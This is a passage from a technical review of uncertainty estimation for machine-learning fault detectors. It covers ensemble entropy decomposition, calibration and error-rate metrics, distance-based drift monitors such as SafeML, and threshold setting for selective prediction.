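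Suppose all four networks give 0.99 for a healthy bearing. Total entropy is only 0.056 and mutual information is zero, so these scores give the operator no reason to doubt the false alarm. If all four gave 0.01 for a cracked bearing, every uncertainty score would be the same, and the operator would see no alarm. The scores depend only on the networks' outputs, so they cannot reveal an error that all the networks share.

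### Scores for a predicted reading

In a detector that uses residuals, each member can output a mean *μ*ₘ and a variance *σ*ₘ². The variance of the combined prediction then splits in a similar way:

total variance = average of the *σ*ₘ² + variance of the *μ*ₘ.

Suppose four networks predict the temperature of the same bearing as 60, 61, 62 and 63 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average of the four variances, which is 1. The epistemic part is the variance of the four predicted temperatures, which is 1.25. The total variance is 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5 degrees.

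The variance of the means misses some disagreements. If two networks both predict 60 degrees, but one has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the other of 5, the epistemic part is zero. Yet a reading of 66 degrees would be alarming under the first network's prediction and ordinary under the second's. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends also computing mutual information, an entropy-based version of the epistemic part, because it depends on the full shape of each predicted distribution.

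### Distance from the training data

Another kind of score measures how far a window's features *f*(*x*), the outputs of the layers before the last one, lie from those of the training windows. If *m*ₖ is the average feature list of the training windows in class *k*, and *S* describes how the features vary and correlate within classes, then the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

*d*(*x*) = min over *k* of √[(*f*(*x*) − *m*ₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *m*ₖ)].

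With one feature, the score is the number of standard deviations between the window and the nearest class average. It doesn't depend on whether the networks disagree, so a window with unusual features can score high even when all four networks give 0.99.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared how well distance scores and many other measures could tell clean ImageNet photographs from artificially corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis score came first, but it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same kind and strength as those in the test, and its advantage vanished when the corruption was stronger. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which is based on a similar idea, came last. It gave a corrupted image a higher score than a clean one only 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For fault detection, this suggests that a distance score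 may work well for the kinds of shift engineers have examples of, and much less well for others.

### What the decomposition should separate

*JUCAL* (2026) sets out the standard view that someone who knew the true class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty, only aleatoric uncertainty. Similarly, if we knew which ensemble member was right, only that member's entropy would remain, so the formula uses the average member entropy to estimate the aleatoric part.

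The main argument for the decomposition is its usefulness. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks and that the two kinds of uncertainty are often hard to separate. The paper still uses mutual information because the measure has a strong conceptual basis and has worked well for choosing which data to label and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

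Critics object that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider someone who knows nothing about an event's probability and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The epistemic part should be at its maximum, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits and the aleatoric part is 0.72. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability is known to be either exactly 0 or exactly 1. The ensemble split between 0.99 and 0.01 is close to this case, with mutual information of 0.637 nats. If two networks instead give 0.3 and two give 0.7, they still favour opposite answers, but mutual information drops to 0.082 nats.

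Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. Entropy, which measures total uncertainty, and mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, have the same maximum, so the aleatoric part would have to be zero, even for a very noisy signal. They argue that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives, at best, a lower bound on the true aleatoric part.

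In their experiments with image classifiers, when they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric estimate rose as expected, but the epistemic estimate usually stayed very low. They also showed random polygons to classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones. A deep ensemble raised both estimates, while a Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around one trained set of weights, raised almost only the epistemic one. The explanation an operator gets for the same unfamiliar input could therefore depend on the method.

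### Does "epistemic" mean "reducible"?

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, can contradict its usual measure, mutual information. Suppose all training data come from one operating condition, in which faulty and healthy labels are as random as coin flips. In a second condition, either all windows are faulty or all are healthy, but it is not known which. Data from the first condition contain no information about which is true, so the mutual information for a window in the second condition stays at 0.693 nats however large the training set becomes. One labelled window from the second condition reduces it to zero. All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the measure, but none of it is by the definition, because more training data of the same kind would not remove it.

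Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The distinction is practical for fault detection because another thousand hours of data at a familiar load may reveal nothing about a load at which nobody has recorded a fault, while a short test at that load might reveal a lot.

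Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some data, but points out that common practice follows the literal definition. Researchers validate estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that they shrink as the training set grows, and some systems respond to high estimates by collecting more of the same data. The broader definition makes the concept consistent, but mutual information alone still doesn't tell an engineer which data to collect.

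Young's results on ensembles are more worrying because an operator reading the scores would blame a noisy signal for uncertainty caused by missing data. In a noisier version of the example, the true mutual information was 0.368 nats, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training. A prediction of 0.5 minimized the loss, so every network converged on it. The resulting scores are the same as those from four networks that all predict 0.5.

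This collapse applies to networks trained across many related problems until they approach the best possible prediction. Young analysed linear models trained on a single dataset that leaves many solutions open, and found that the ensemble's disagreement depends on how widely the starting weights are scattered. Doubling that spread quadruples the ensemble's variance, even with the same data. Practical deep ensembles probably lie between these two extremes. Their disagreement may still be useful, but both results show that its size depends on training choices as well as on missing knowledge.

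*Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) criticises estimates of epistemic uncertainty for neglecting model bias, meaning errors that come from the form of the model itself. If every network in an ensemble has the same bias, they can all give a healthy bearing the same fault probability of 0.99. The epistemic score is then zero, even though the error comes from a lack of knowledge.

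### Starting from the decision instead

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats mutual information as an estimate of how much a model's entropy would fall with unlimited new data. This estimate can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. In some earlier experiments, assuming that all of the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate. Mutual information was still better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label. The paper suggests this is because mutual information tracks what the next observation would reveal about the model's weights, which matters more for choosing examples than the long-run reduction in entropy.

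The paper recommends starting from the decision and the losses it could lead to. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance when the loss is the squared error of a prediction, and the entropy when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

Other losses can give very different rankings. Suppose an unnecessary inspection has a loss of 1, a missed fault has a loss of 100, and a justified inspection adds no loss. For a window with a 50% probability of a fault, the best action is to inspect, with an expected loss of 0.5. At a 1% probability, inspecting is still best, with an expected loss of 0.99 compared with 1 for continuing. By this measure, the 1% window is about twice as uncertain as the 50% window, although its entropy is only 0.056 nats instead of 0.693. Entropy is a reasonable general-purpose score,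 but it does not reflect how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm.

### What a small ensemble can express

Some problems arise because ensembles are small. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the aleatoric and epistemic scores cannot vary independently when the average member entropy is at or below log(2)/*N*, where *N* is the number of members. This limit is 0.173 nats for four members. They prove the exact shape of the restricted region for two classes, and simulations support it for more than two.

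The restriction is clearest when the members are completely certain. Four such members can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2 between "healthy" and "faulty", so mutual information can only be 0, 0.562 or 0.693 nats. If the members are nearly certain and disagree slightly, the formula attributes most of the uncertainty to the signal (the aleatoric part). For example, if three networks give a fault probability of 0 and the fourth gives 0.1, the average member entropy is 0.081 nats and mutual information is only 0.036 nats, even though the fourth network causes all of the uncertainty.

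Larger networks tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty dropped to about 20% in the largest. Adding ensemble members raised the share. The larger networks were still better at detecting unfamiliar images, so a smaller epistemic score is not necessarily less useful. But because a score's usual range can change with network size, engineers should not carry it over from one network to another.

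### Alternative measures

Mutual information compares each member with the average of all members, as if the average were the truth. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, compare the members with each other instead. Their epistemic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over all pairs:

(1/*M*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p*ⱼ).

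For the ensemble split between 0.99 and 0.01, this gives 2.25 nats. If the networks become more extreme and give 0.999 and 0.001, it rises to 3.45, while mutual information increases only from 0.637 to 0.685. But the score has no upper limit, so one member with a probability near zero can dominate it. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss a version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each pair with the pair's own average. This version cannot exceed one bit, but it is less sensitive to extreme predictions.

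Schweighofer and colleagues tested how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. With Monte Carlo dropout, the pairwise score raised this rate from 68.2% to 72.0%. With a deep ensemble, which combines different full networks, the rate rose only from 71.7% to 71.8%. On a second set of difficult images, the pairwise score lowered the same ensemble's rate from 89.0% to 88.0%. The pairwise score may therefore help with dropout, but these results give little reason to prefer it for deep ensembles.

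Other proposals compute a separate score for each class. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance of the members' probabilities for a class as the epistemic part and the average of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) as the aleatoric part. Separate scores help when some disagreements matter more than others. Suppose two networks are certain of an inner-ring crack and two of an outer-ring crack. Mutual information is 0.693 nats, the same as if two were certain of a crack and two of "healthy". But the variance for "healthy" is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, and only in the second case is it unclear whether to raise an alarm. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also divides epistemic uncertainty into contributions from each class.

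### How strongly the two estimates correlate

If the aleatoric and epistemic scores nearly always rise and fall together, an operator learns little more from computing both than from computing one. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when both order the inputs identically. On ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the decomposition. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

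Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous photographs are also underrepresented in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45, and attributed the rest to the formulas. When they paired the Mahalanobis distance with the score of an ordinary network, the correlation was only 0.15, so using two separate measures may work better than splitting one.

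De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone does not prove failure, because accurate estimates must correlate if the two kinds of uncertainty occur together in a dataset. They therefore varied one kind at a time. Shrinking the training set should mainly affect the epistemic estimate, and randomly swapping labels should mainly affect the aleatoric one.

In an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate changed with training-set size, as it should, and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of label noise. The aleatoric estimate changed with label noise, but it also had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of training-set size. On four smaller datasets, no method kept both estimates independent. Separating them was particularly difficult on a set of brain recordings, which are probably closer to vibration data than photographs are because they are noisy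 sensor signals.

The aleatoric error also varies in direction. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate rose with more training data, whereas Wimmer and colleagues found that it fell. One possible reason is that de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on small datasets, which may have made those networks overconfident.

Starting from pretrained weights made the separation much worse. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the effect of label noise. Engineers with few fault recordings may be tempted to use such an ensemble. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining could also help explain the ImageNet correlations in the earlier benchmark, but it cannot explain the even higher correlations on CIFAR-10, where they say the networks were trained from scratch.

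Neither study rules out useful epistemic scores, but neither tested fault detectors. De Jong and colleagues measured averages over whole datasets, and caution that good separation on average does not guarantee it for an individual input. An operator must choose between a new recording and an expert's opinion for a single window.

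## Measuring uncertainty for the model as a whole

Deciding whether a detector is good enough to install takes more than sample-level scores, so engineers compute model-level measures over a whole test set. Most of these measures compare the detector's outputs with known correct answers. Others need no correct answers and can be computed on live data, but they give only indirect evidence about errors.

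### Error rates and tests without failures

The simplest model-level measure is the error rate, *p̂* = errors / *n*, where *n* is the number of test samples. Another test set would give a slightly different figure, so engineers add a confidence bound. When there are plenty of errors, the upper 95% bound is roughly

*p̂* + 1.645 × √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*].

In the motor study by Mari and colleagues, the x-axis network made 214 errors on 19,992 windows, an error rate of 1.07%. The upper bound on that rate is 1.19% if the windows are independent.

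If a test produces no errors, this formula gives a useless bound of zero. The calculation then starts from the chance of a clean test. With a true failure rate of *p*, the probability that *n* independent samples all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a rate below *p* with 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*).

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 samples without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. The number of samples is roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate to be ruled out. If one failure occurs, the 1-in-1,000 bound takes about 4,740 samples instead. The 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that a detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the 2,995-sample test only about 5% of the time.

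The samples must also match the claim. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) gives the example of an automated inspection system that must let fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect. Testing this on randomly chosen products takes 29,956 of them, with no defects missed. If 1% of the plant's products are already known to be defective, it is enough to show that inspection misses fewer than 1% of the defects, which takes only 299 defective products, all of them caught. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one fault in a thousand on a type of pump takes 2,995 separate faults. Healthy recordings do not count towards this total, and reliable pumps may never produce that many faults.

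### Why windows are not independent samples

Windows are so short that a test can reach these numbers quickly. At 85 milliseconds each, 2,995 back-to-back windows take just over four minutes to record. If each window of 1,024 readings starts only 64 readings after the previous one, recording takes 16 seconds. With that overlap, however, neighbouring windows share 94% of their readings, so a detector that classifies one correctly will almost certainly classify the next one correctly too.

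Removing the overlap does not solve the problem, because windows from one machine still share the same bearing, mounting and sensor, and often the same fault. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If each machine contributes *m* windows and the errors within a machine have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* windows are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Suppose 3,000 windows come from ten machines and *ρ* is 0.1. They are worth about 97 independent samples, so a clean test supports only an error rate below about 3%. If *ρ* is 1, the detector is either right about every window from a machine or wrong about every one. Ten machines without an error then support only a failure rate below 26% of machines. A clean test cannot show which value of *ρ* applies, since estimating it requires some errors.

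The bound of 1.19% for the motor study can therefore apply, at best, to further windows from the same four motors.

### Calibration error

If a detector is calibrated, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the test samples into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

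where *n*_b is the number of samples in bin *b*. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result is sensitive to the size of the bins. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 windows a confidence of 92% and is right about 98% of them, and gives another 1,000 a confidence of 98% and is right about 92%. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, both averages are 95% and the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 95% raises the ECE to 6 percentage points.

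A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If 1% of the test windows are faulty, a detector that gives every window a 1% probability of a fault has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, although it cannot tell faulty windows from healthy ones. A detector that always gives the correct class a probability of 99% classifies every window correctly, yet its ECE is worse, at 1 percentage point, because its confidence is 99% and its accuracy is 100%.

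### Negative log-likelihood and Brier score

Two other measures depend on both calibration and how well the detector separates the classes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss from training, averaged over the test set:

NLL = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ(correct class),

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted distribution for sample *i*. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

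Brier = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ Σₖ [*p*ᵢ(*k*) − *y*ᵢ(*k*)]²,

where *y*ᵢ(*k*) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. The useless detector has an NLL of 0.056 nats and a Brier score of 0.020, compared with 0.010 and 0.0002 for the detector that gives the correct class 99%, so both measures rank them sensibly.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score penalize confident mistakes differently. If the detector gives the correct class a probability of 1%, that sample adds 4.6 nats to the NLL sum. If the probability is one in a million, the sample adds 13.8 nats. With two classes, its Brier contribution rises only from 1.96 to 2.00. A few extremely confident mistakes can therefore dominate the NLL. This is reasonable if such mistakes are the main danger, but it makes comparisons on small test sets unstable.

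Sicking and colleagues describe the NLL as a hybrid of performance and uncertainty quality. It can improve because the detector makes fewer errors or only because its confidence is more accurate, so engineers also need the error rate and a calibration measure. Gillis and Trappenberg also recommend using several measures, partly because calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour after a distribution shift.

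### Ranking errors and averaging uncertainty

The measures so far apply to predicted probabilities. To evaluate an uncertainty score such as mutual information, researchers usually check whether errors get higher scores than correct answers. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures this as the share of pairs of one error and one correct answer in which the error has the higher score, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. To evaluate how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers instead pair each unfamiliar sample with each familiar one.

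AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it. It doesn't provide a threshold or an error rate. It can also average over very different kinds of error. Suppose half of a detector's errors score higher than every correct answer, while the other half have the same scores as typical correct answers. The AUROC would be about 0.75, even though the score can't distinguish half of the errors from typical correct answers.

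Another option is to average each sample's uncertainty, such as its entropy, over a data set. This requires no labels, so a plant can track the average during operation. But the average stays low when the networks are confidently wrong, and rare problems barely change it. If 100 of 10,000 windows go from zero entropy to the two-class maximum of 0.693 nats, the average rises by only 0.007 nats.

### How a good average can hide a missed fault type

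Suppose a test set contains 10,000 independent samples, 100 of which come from bearings with damaged balls. The detector classifies all 100 as healthy and every other sample correctly, so its accuracy is 99%, with an upper bound on its error rate of about 1.2%. Suppose also that it assigns 99% confidence to every answer, whether "healthy" or "faulty".

| | All 10,000 samples | The 100 ball faults | The other 9,900 |
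|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Average confidence | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 99 points | 1 point |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.056 | 4.605 | 0.010 |
| Brier score | 0.020 | 1.960 | 0.0002 |

The detector is perfectly calibrated over the whole test set, even though its 99% confidence is wrong every time a ball is damaged. The overall figures are correct as averages but give almost no information about a given window, and conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is the same kind of average. AUROC does show a problem here, because every sample has the same uncertainty and AUROC is therefore 0.5.

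Overall accuracy can conceal poor performance on a rare fault type. In *Scalable and reliable deep transfer learning for intelligent fault detection*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested a detector on ten types of sensor fault from a real aircraft. Weighting their detection rates by the number of windows gives an overall accuracy of about 81%, but for one type the detector correctly identified only 36% of 169 windows. Because that type was rare, identifying all 169 correctly would have raised overall accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Some of the misclassified windows may still have raised an alarm for a different fault.

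One remedy is to compute every measure separately for each fault type. Sicking and colleagues also point to the expected tail loss, which averages only the worst cases. In the ball-fault example, the average NLL is 4.605 over the worst 1% of samples, compared with 0.056 over all samples. But neither remedy can reveal a weakness on a fault missing from the test set.

Recalibration does not necessarily help either. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores *z* by one number before the softmax function, which raises or lowers the detector's confidence everywhere. *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, a study of industrial fault diagnosis, acknowledges that temperature scaling cannot correct miscalibration specific to certain classes or regions. In the ball-fault example, confidence should fall for ball faults and rise for everything else, but dividing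 by one number moves it in the same direction for both.

### A paired measure for one fault detector

Li and colleagues define a model-level and a sample-level measure of uncertainty for the same detector. The detector learns to recognise faults under one set of conditions, then adapts to another using 600 labelled windows. A convolutional network extracts features from each window and combines them with a global random variable *z*, drawn from a normal distribution for the whole model. The detector uses this combination to build a separate distribution of internal features *u* for each window.

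The model-level measure is the variance of the global variable. For the sample-level measure, the software draws *u* 100 times for one window *x* and examines the spread of the resulting class probabilities. Li and colleagues describe both in words and plot the 100 results. In symbols, with variance as the measure of spread, they become

model level: *U* = Var(*z*)

sample level: *U*(*x*, *k*) = (1/100) × Σ [*p*ₛ(*k*) − *p̄*(*k*)]²,

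where *p*ₛ(*k*) is the probability of class *k* in draw *s* and *p̄*(*k*) is the average over the draws. The two are connected because *z* enters the calculation for every window. A wider spread in *z* can therefore widen the results for all windows, but later layers determine how much, so no fixed formula converts one measure into the other. Averaging *U*(*x*, *k*) over a test set does not give *U*.

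According to Li and colleagues, the global variance indicates the model's average output error over the data set. Some of their results fit this. The variance fell during training as accuracy rose. The aircraft tasks also had higher variance on average than a set of bearing tasks (0.52 compared with 0.38) and lower accuracy (86.5% compared with 90.3%).

On the twelve bearing tasks, however, the larger of two networks was more accurate in all twelve but had the higher variance in ten. An engineer who chose the network with the lower variance would usually have picked the less accurate one. Within each network, tasks with higher variance tended to have lower accuracy, but the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.6 for the larger network and −0.2 for the smaller. The global variance may help to compare the difficulty of tasks for one design, but it is not an error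 rate and its definition does not bound one.

The evidence for the sample-level measure consists of three illustrated windows. In one, the detector gave the wrong fault type a probability above 0.8, but the 100 draws varied widely for both the wrong type and the correct one, which was a warning missing from the probability alone. Three examples cannot establish how often the spread gives such a warning.

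### Comparing live data with the training data

After installation, the correct answers usually stop arriving, so engineers can no longer compute an error rate. They can still check whether the incoming data resemble the training data. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed a monitor that does this for any classifier:

1. After training, store the distribution of each feature for each class, such as the strength of the vibration in healthy windows.
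2. In operation, collect a batch of windows and group them by predicted class.
3. Measure the distance between each live distribution and the stored one.
4. Accept the classifier's answers if the distance is below a threshold. If it is slightly above, collect more data. If it is far above, call an operator.

The distances compare cumulative distributions *F*(*v*), the share of windows in which a feature is at or below a value *v*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

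*D* = max over *v* of |*F*_training(*v*) − *F*_live(*v*)|.

If 60% of the training windows but only 35% of the live windows have a vibration strength below a certain value, *D* is at least 0.25. The Wasserstein distance measures the area between the curves, and the Cramér–von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps between them.

The original method did not specify a batch size or threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) developed a way to set both, using classifiers that recognised safe, moderate and dangerous driving in a simulator. A power analysis, which estimates how many samples a test needs to detect a given difference, gave 91 samples. They added a margin and used 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. They set the initial threshold to the distance between misclassified test samples and the training data, then raised it in small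 steps to reduce false alarms.

With a nearest-neighbour classifier, misclassified samples had an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.083 from the training data, compared with 0.019 for correctly classified ones. This supports the idea that larger distances indicate errors, but a live monitor receives batches that mix correct and incorrect answers. For the alarm test, Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as bad only if the classifier got all 120 samples wrong, and as good if its accuracy was 80%. They found suitable thresholds for moderate driving with most of the distances, but the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving. Consecutive frames are far from independent, so the power analysis probably overestimates how much information 120 of them contain.

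Collecting a batch causes a delay. With 85-millisecond bearing windows, 120 windows take about ten seconds, which is acceptable for most machines. With the 30-second windows that Li and colleagues used for aircraft, they take an hour. A batch also hides isolated problems. If all 120 windows have the same predicted class, replacing one can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 1/120, or 0.008.

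*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications of SafeML from intrusion detection to the inspection of offshore wind-turbine blades, and extensions to time series and regression. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, also cites SafeML, but this does not validate any particular threshold. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge, and SafeML's documentation gives no universally safe batch size or threshold.

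### Turning a distance into an estimated error rate

An alert from this kind of monitor means that the live batch differs from the training data by more than the threshold, which does not necessarily mean that the classifier is wrong. A new load can shift every feature while the classifier remains accurate. Accuracy can also fall without an alert, because the monitor examines one feature at a time and averages the distances. If vibration normally rises with shaft speed but now falls as speed rises, both features can keep the same individual distributions, and their distances are then zero.

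In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) tried to convert the distance into an expected error rate. They built calibration batches with different shares of misclassified traffic signs, some corrupted with artificial frost and fog. They fitted a curve that estimates error rate from distance and tested it on new batches of 50 images. The table gives the results for the Cramér–von Mises distance, with the monitor set to reject any batch whose estimated error rate was above 50%.

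| Corruption in the test | Batches with more than half errors | Rejected | Rejected wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | 8 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Motion blur and defocus | 8 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

The monitor found most of the bad batches even when both corruptions were new, but about half of its alerts were then false. Because there were so few bad batches, finding all eight supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 31%, by the same calculation as for tests without failures. That bound also assumes independent batches, which is doubtful because Farhad and colleagues made them with a sliding window.

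At a stricter limit of 40% errors, the new method missed 23 bad batches, while the older fixed threshold missed 103 even after fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the published counts imply different totals of bad batches for the two methods (132 and 105), but the gap is wide. The more serious limitation for fault detection, which Farhad and colleagues mention, is that a sliding window over time-ordered data may not produce calibration batches across the whole range of accuracies. If a plant has few recorded failures, the curve could be hard to calibrate where it matters most.

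### Bayesian autoencoders for drift

A distance monitor cannot distinguish a change in the machine from a degraded sensor. Yong, Fathy and Brintrup (2021) looked for a way to separate these cases in *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and one trained on healthy data tends to reconstruct unfamiliar signals poorly.

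Yong and colleagues used a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors and 60-second working cycles. At one reading per second, each cycle gives 1,020 numbers, which an autoencoder compresses to three. They trained ten autoencoders on 70% of the cycles with a healthy cooler and kept the rest for testing. To approximate sampling from the posterior, they added a penalty that pulled each network's weights towards its own random values. For each reading, they computed the reconstruction error, the aleatoric uncertainty and the epistemic uncertainty, which was the variance of the ten reconstructions. Detecting a fault this way takes at least one cycle, and comparing distributions of scores, as they did, takes many.

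Cycles in which the cooler worked at only 20% or 3% efficiency simulated a change in the machine. Noise or a constant offset of 5–25%, added to one sensor at a time, simulated sensor faults. In an example with the nearly failed cooler, the reconstruction error barely rose, but both uncertainties increased significantly. With a noisy or offset sensor, the reconstruction error rose quickly and the uncertainties changed much less. In a plot of all three scores, the conditions formed separate clusters.

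An operator could use this pattern to decide whether to inspect the cooler or the sensor, but Yong and colleagues judged the separation only by eye and did not measure how often such decisions would be correct. The cooler fault also affected several sensors at once, whereas each simulated sensor fault affected only one, so the uncertainties may have reflected the number of affected sensors rather than the cause. In addition, the aleatoric uncertainty, which is usually interpreted as a measure of noise, did not rise when the team added noise to a sensor.

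## Turning an uncertainty score into a flag

An uncertainty score affects safety only if it changes what the operator or the machine does. Usually the software accepts the detector's answer for a window if the score is below a threshold. If the score is above it, the software raises a flag and either sends the window to a person or takes an action that is safe whichever answer is correct, such as reducing the load or stopping the machine. In some detectors that use residuals, a flag instead suppresses the alarm, so a wrong flag can hide a real fault.

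The right response to a flag depends on the machine. A plant with a standby pump can switch pumps at the first doubtful window, but a helicopter in flight cannot stop its gearbox. Human review that takes ten minutes is no help with a fault that develops in seconds. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) argues that missing a high-risk state can be worse than withholding an answer and triggering a safety intervention. Its software therefore applies an extra penalty for such misses in determining whether to accept a fast network's prediction.

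### Selective prediction

Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines it with a predictor *f* and a selection function *s*. The system returns *f*(*x*) if *s*(*x*) = 1 and no answer if *s*(*x*) = 0. With an uncertainty score *u*(*x*) and a threshold *τ*, *s*(*x*) is 1 whenever *u*(*x*) is below *τ*. Two numbers then describe the system:

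coverage = P[*s*(*X*) = 1]

selective risk = E[loss | *s*(*X*) = 1].

Coverage is the share of windows whose answers the system accepts. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the score ranks errors well, also reduces the risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). In the motor study by Mari and colleagues, the y-axis network's risk fell from 4.5% at 100% coverage to 1.6% at 92.8% coverage.

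A stricter threshold can add a lot of review work without measurably reducing errors. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least 0.90. Out of 270 test cases, it accepted 33 and sent the other 237 to a person. All 33 accepted answers were correct, but the classifier made only two errors in all 270 cases. Both had a confidence below 0.60, so reviewing only the 14 cases below that level would have caught them. Two errors are too few to justify either threshold. Even with no errors in the 33 accepted answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on their error rate is about 9%.

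The uncertainty score can come from the input signal instead of the network. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (Wu, Lee and Chen, 2026) classified power-line disturbances as severe or not. It accepted an answer only if the signal showed signs of critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Accepting 63% of answers raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, to 0.750, from 0.696 when every answer was accepted. Accepting 80% raised it only to 0.700. In the paper's main test, the same model scored 0.837 without the filter, so the choice of test affected F1 more than the filter did.

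If the costs of errors and review are known, they determine the threshold. Under Chow's rule, a classifier should withhold an answer when the expected cost of giving it exceeds the cost of withholding it. Suppose a missed fault costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 2. If the probability of a fault is *p*, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 100*p* and answering "faulty" has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*). Review therefore has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 2% and 80%. The range is asymmetric because a missed fault costs more than a false alarm. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and they are often wrong on unfamiliar windows.

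### Setting the threshold from recorded data

Engineers therefore often set the threshold from scores on recorded windows. Han and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis approach*, use a deep ensemble and issue a warning when its uncertainty is too high. They borrow a common rule for spotting outliers:

*τ* = *Q*₃ + 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁),

where a quarter of the scores on familiar validation windows lie below *Q*₁ and three quarters lie below *Q*₃. If *Q*₁ is 0.01 nats and *Q*₃ is 0.03, the threshold is 0.06.

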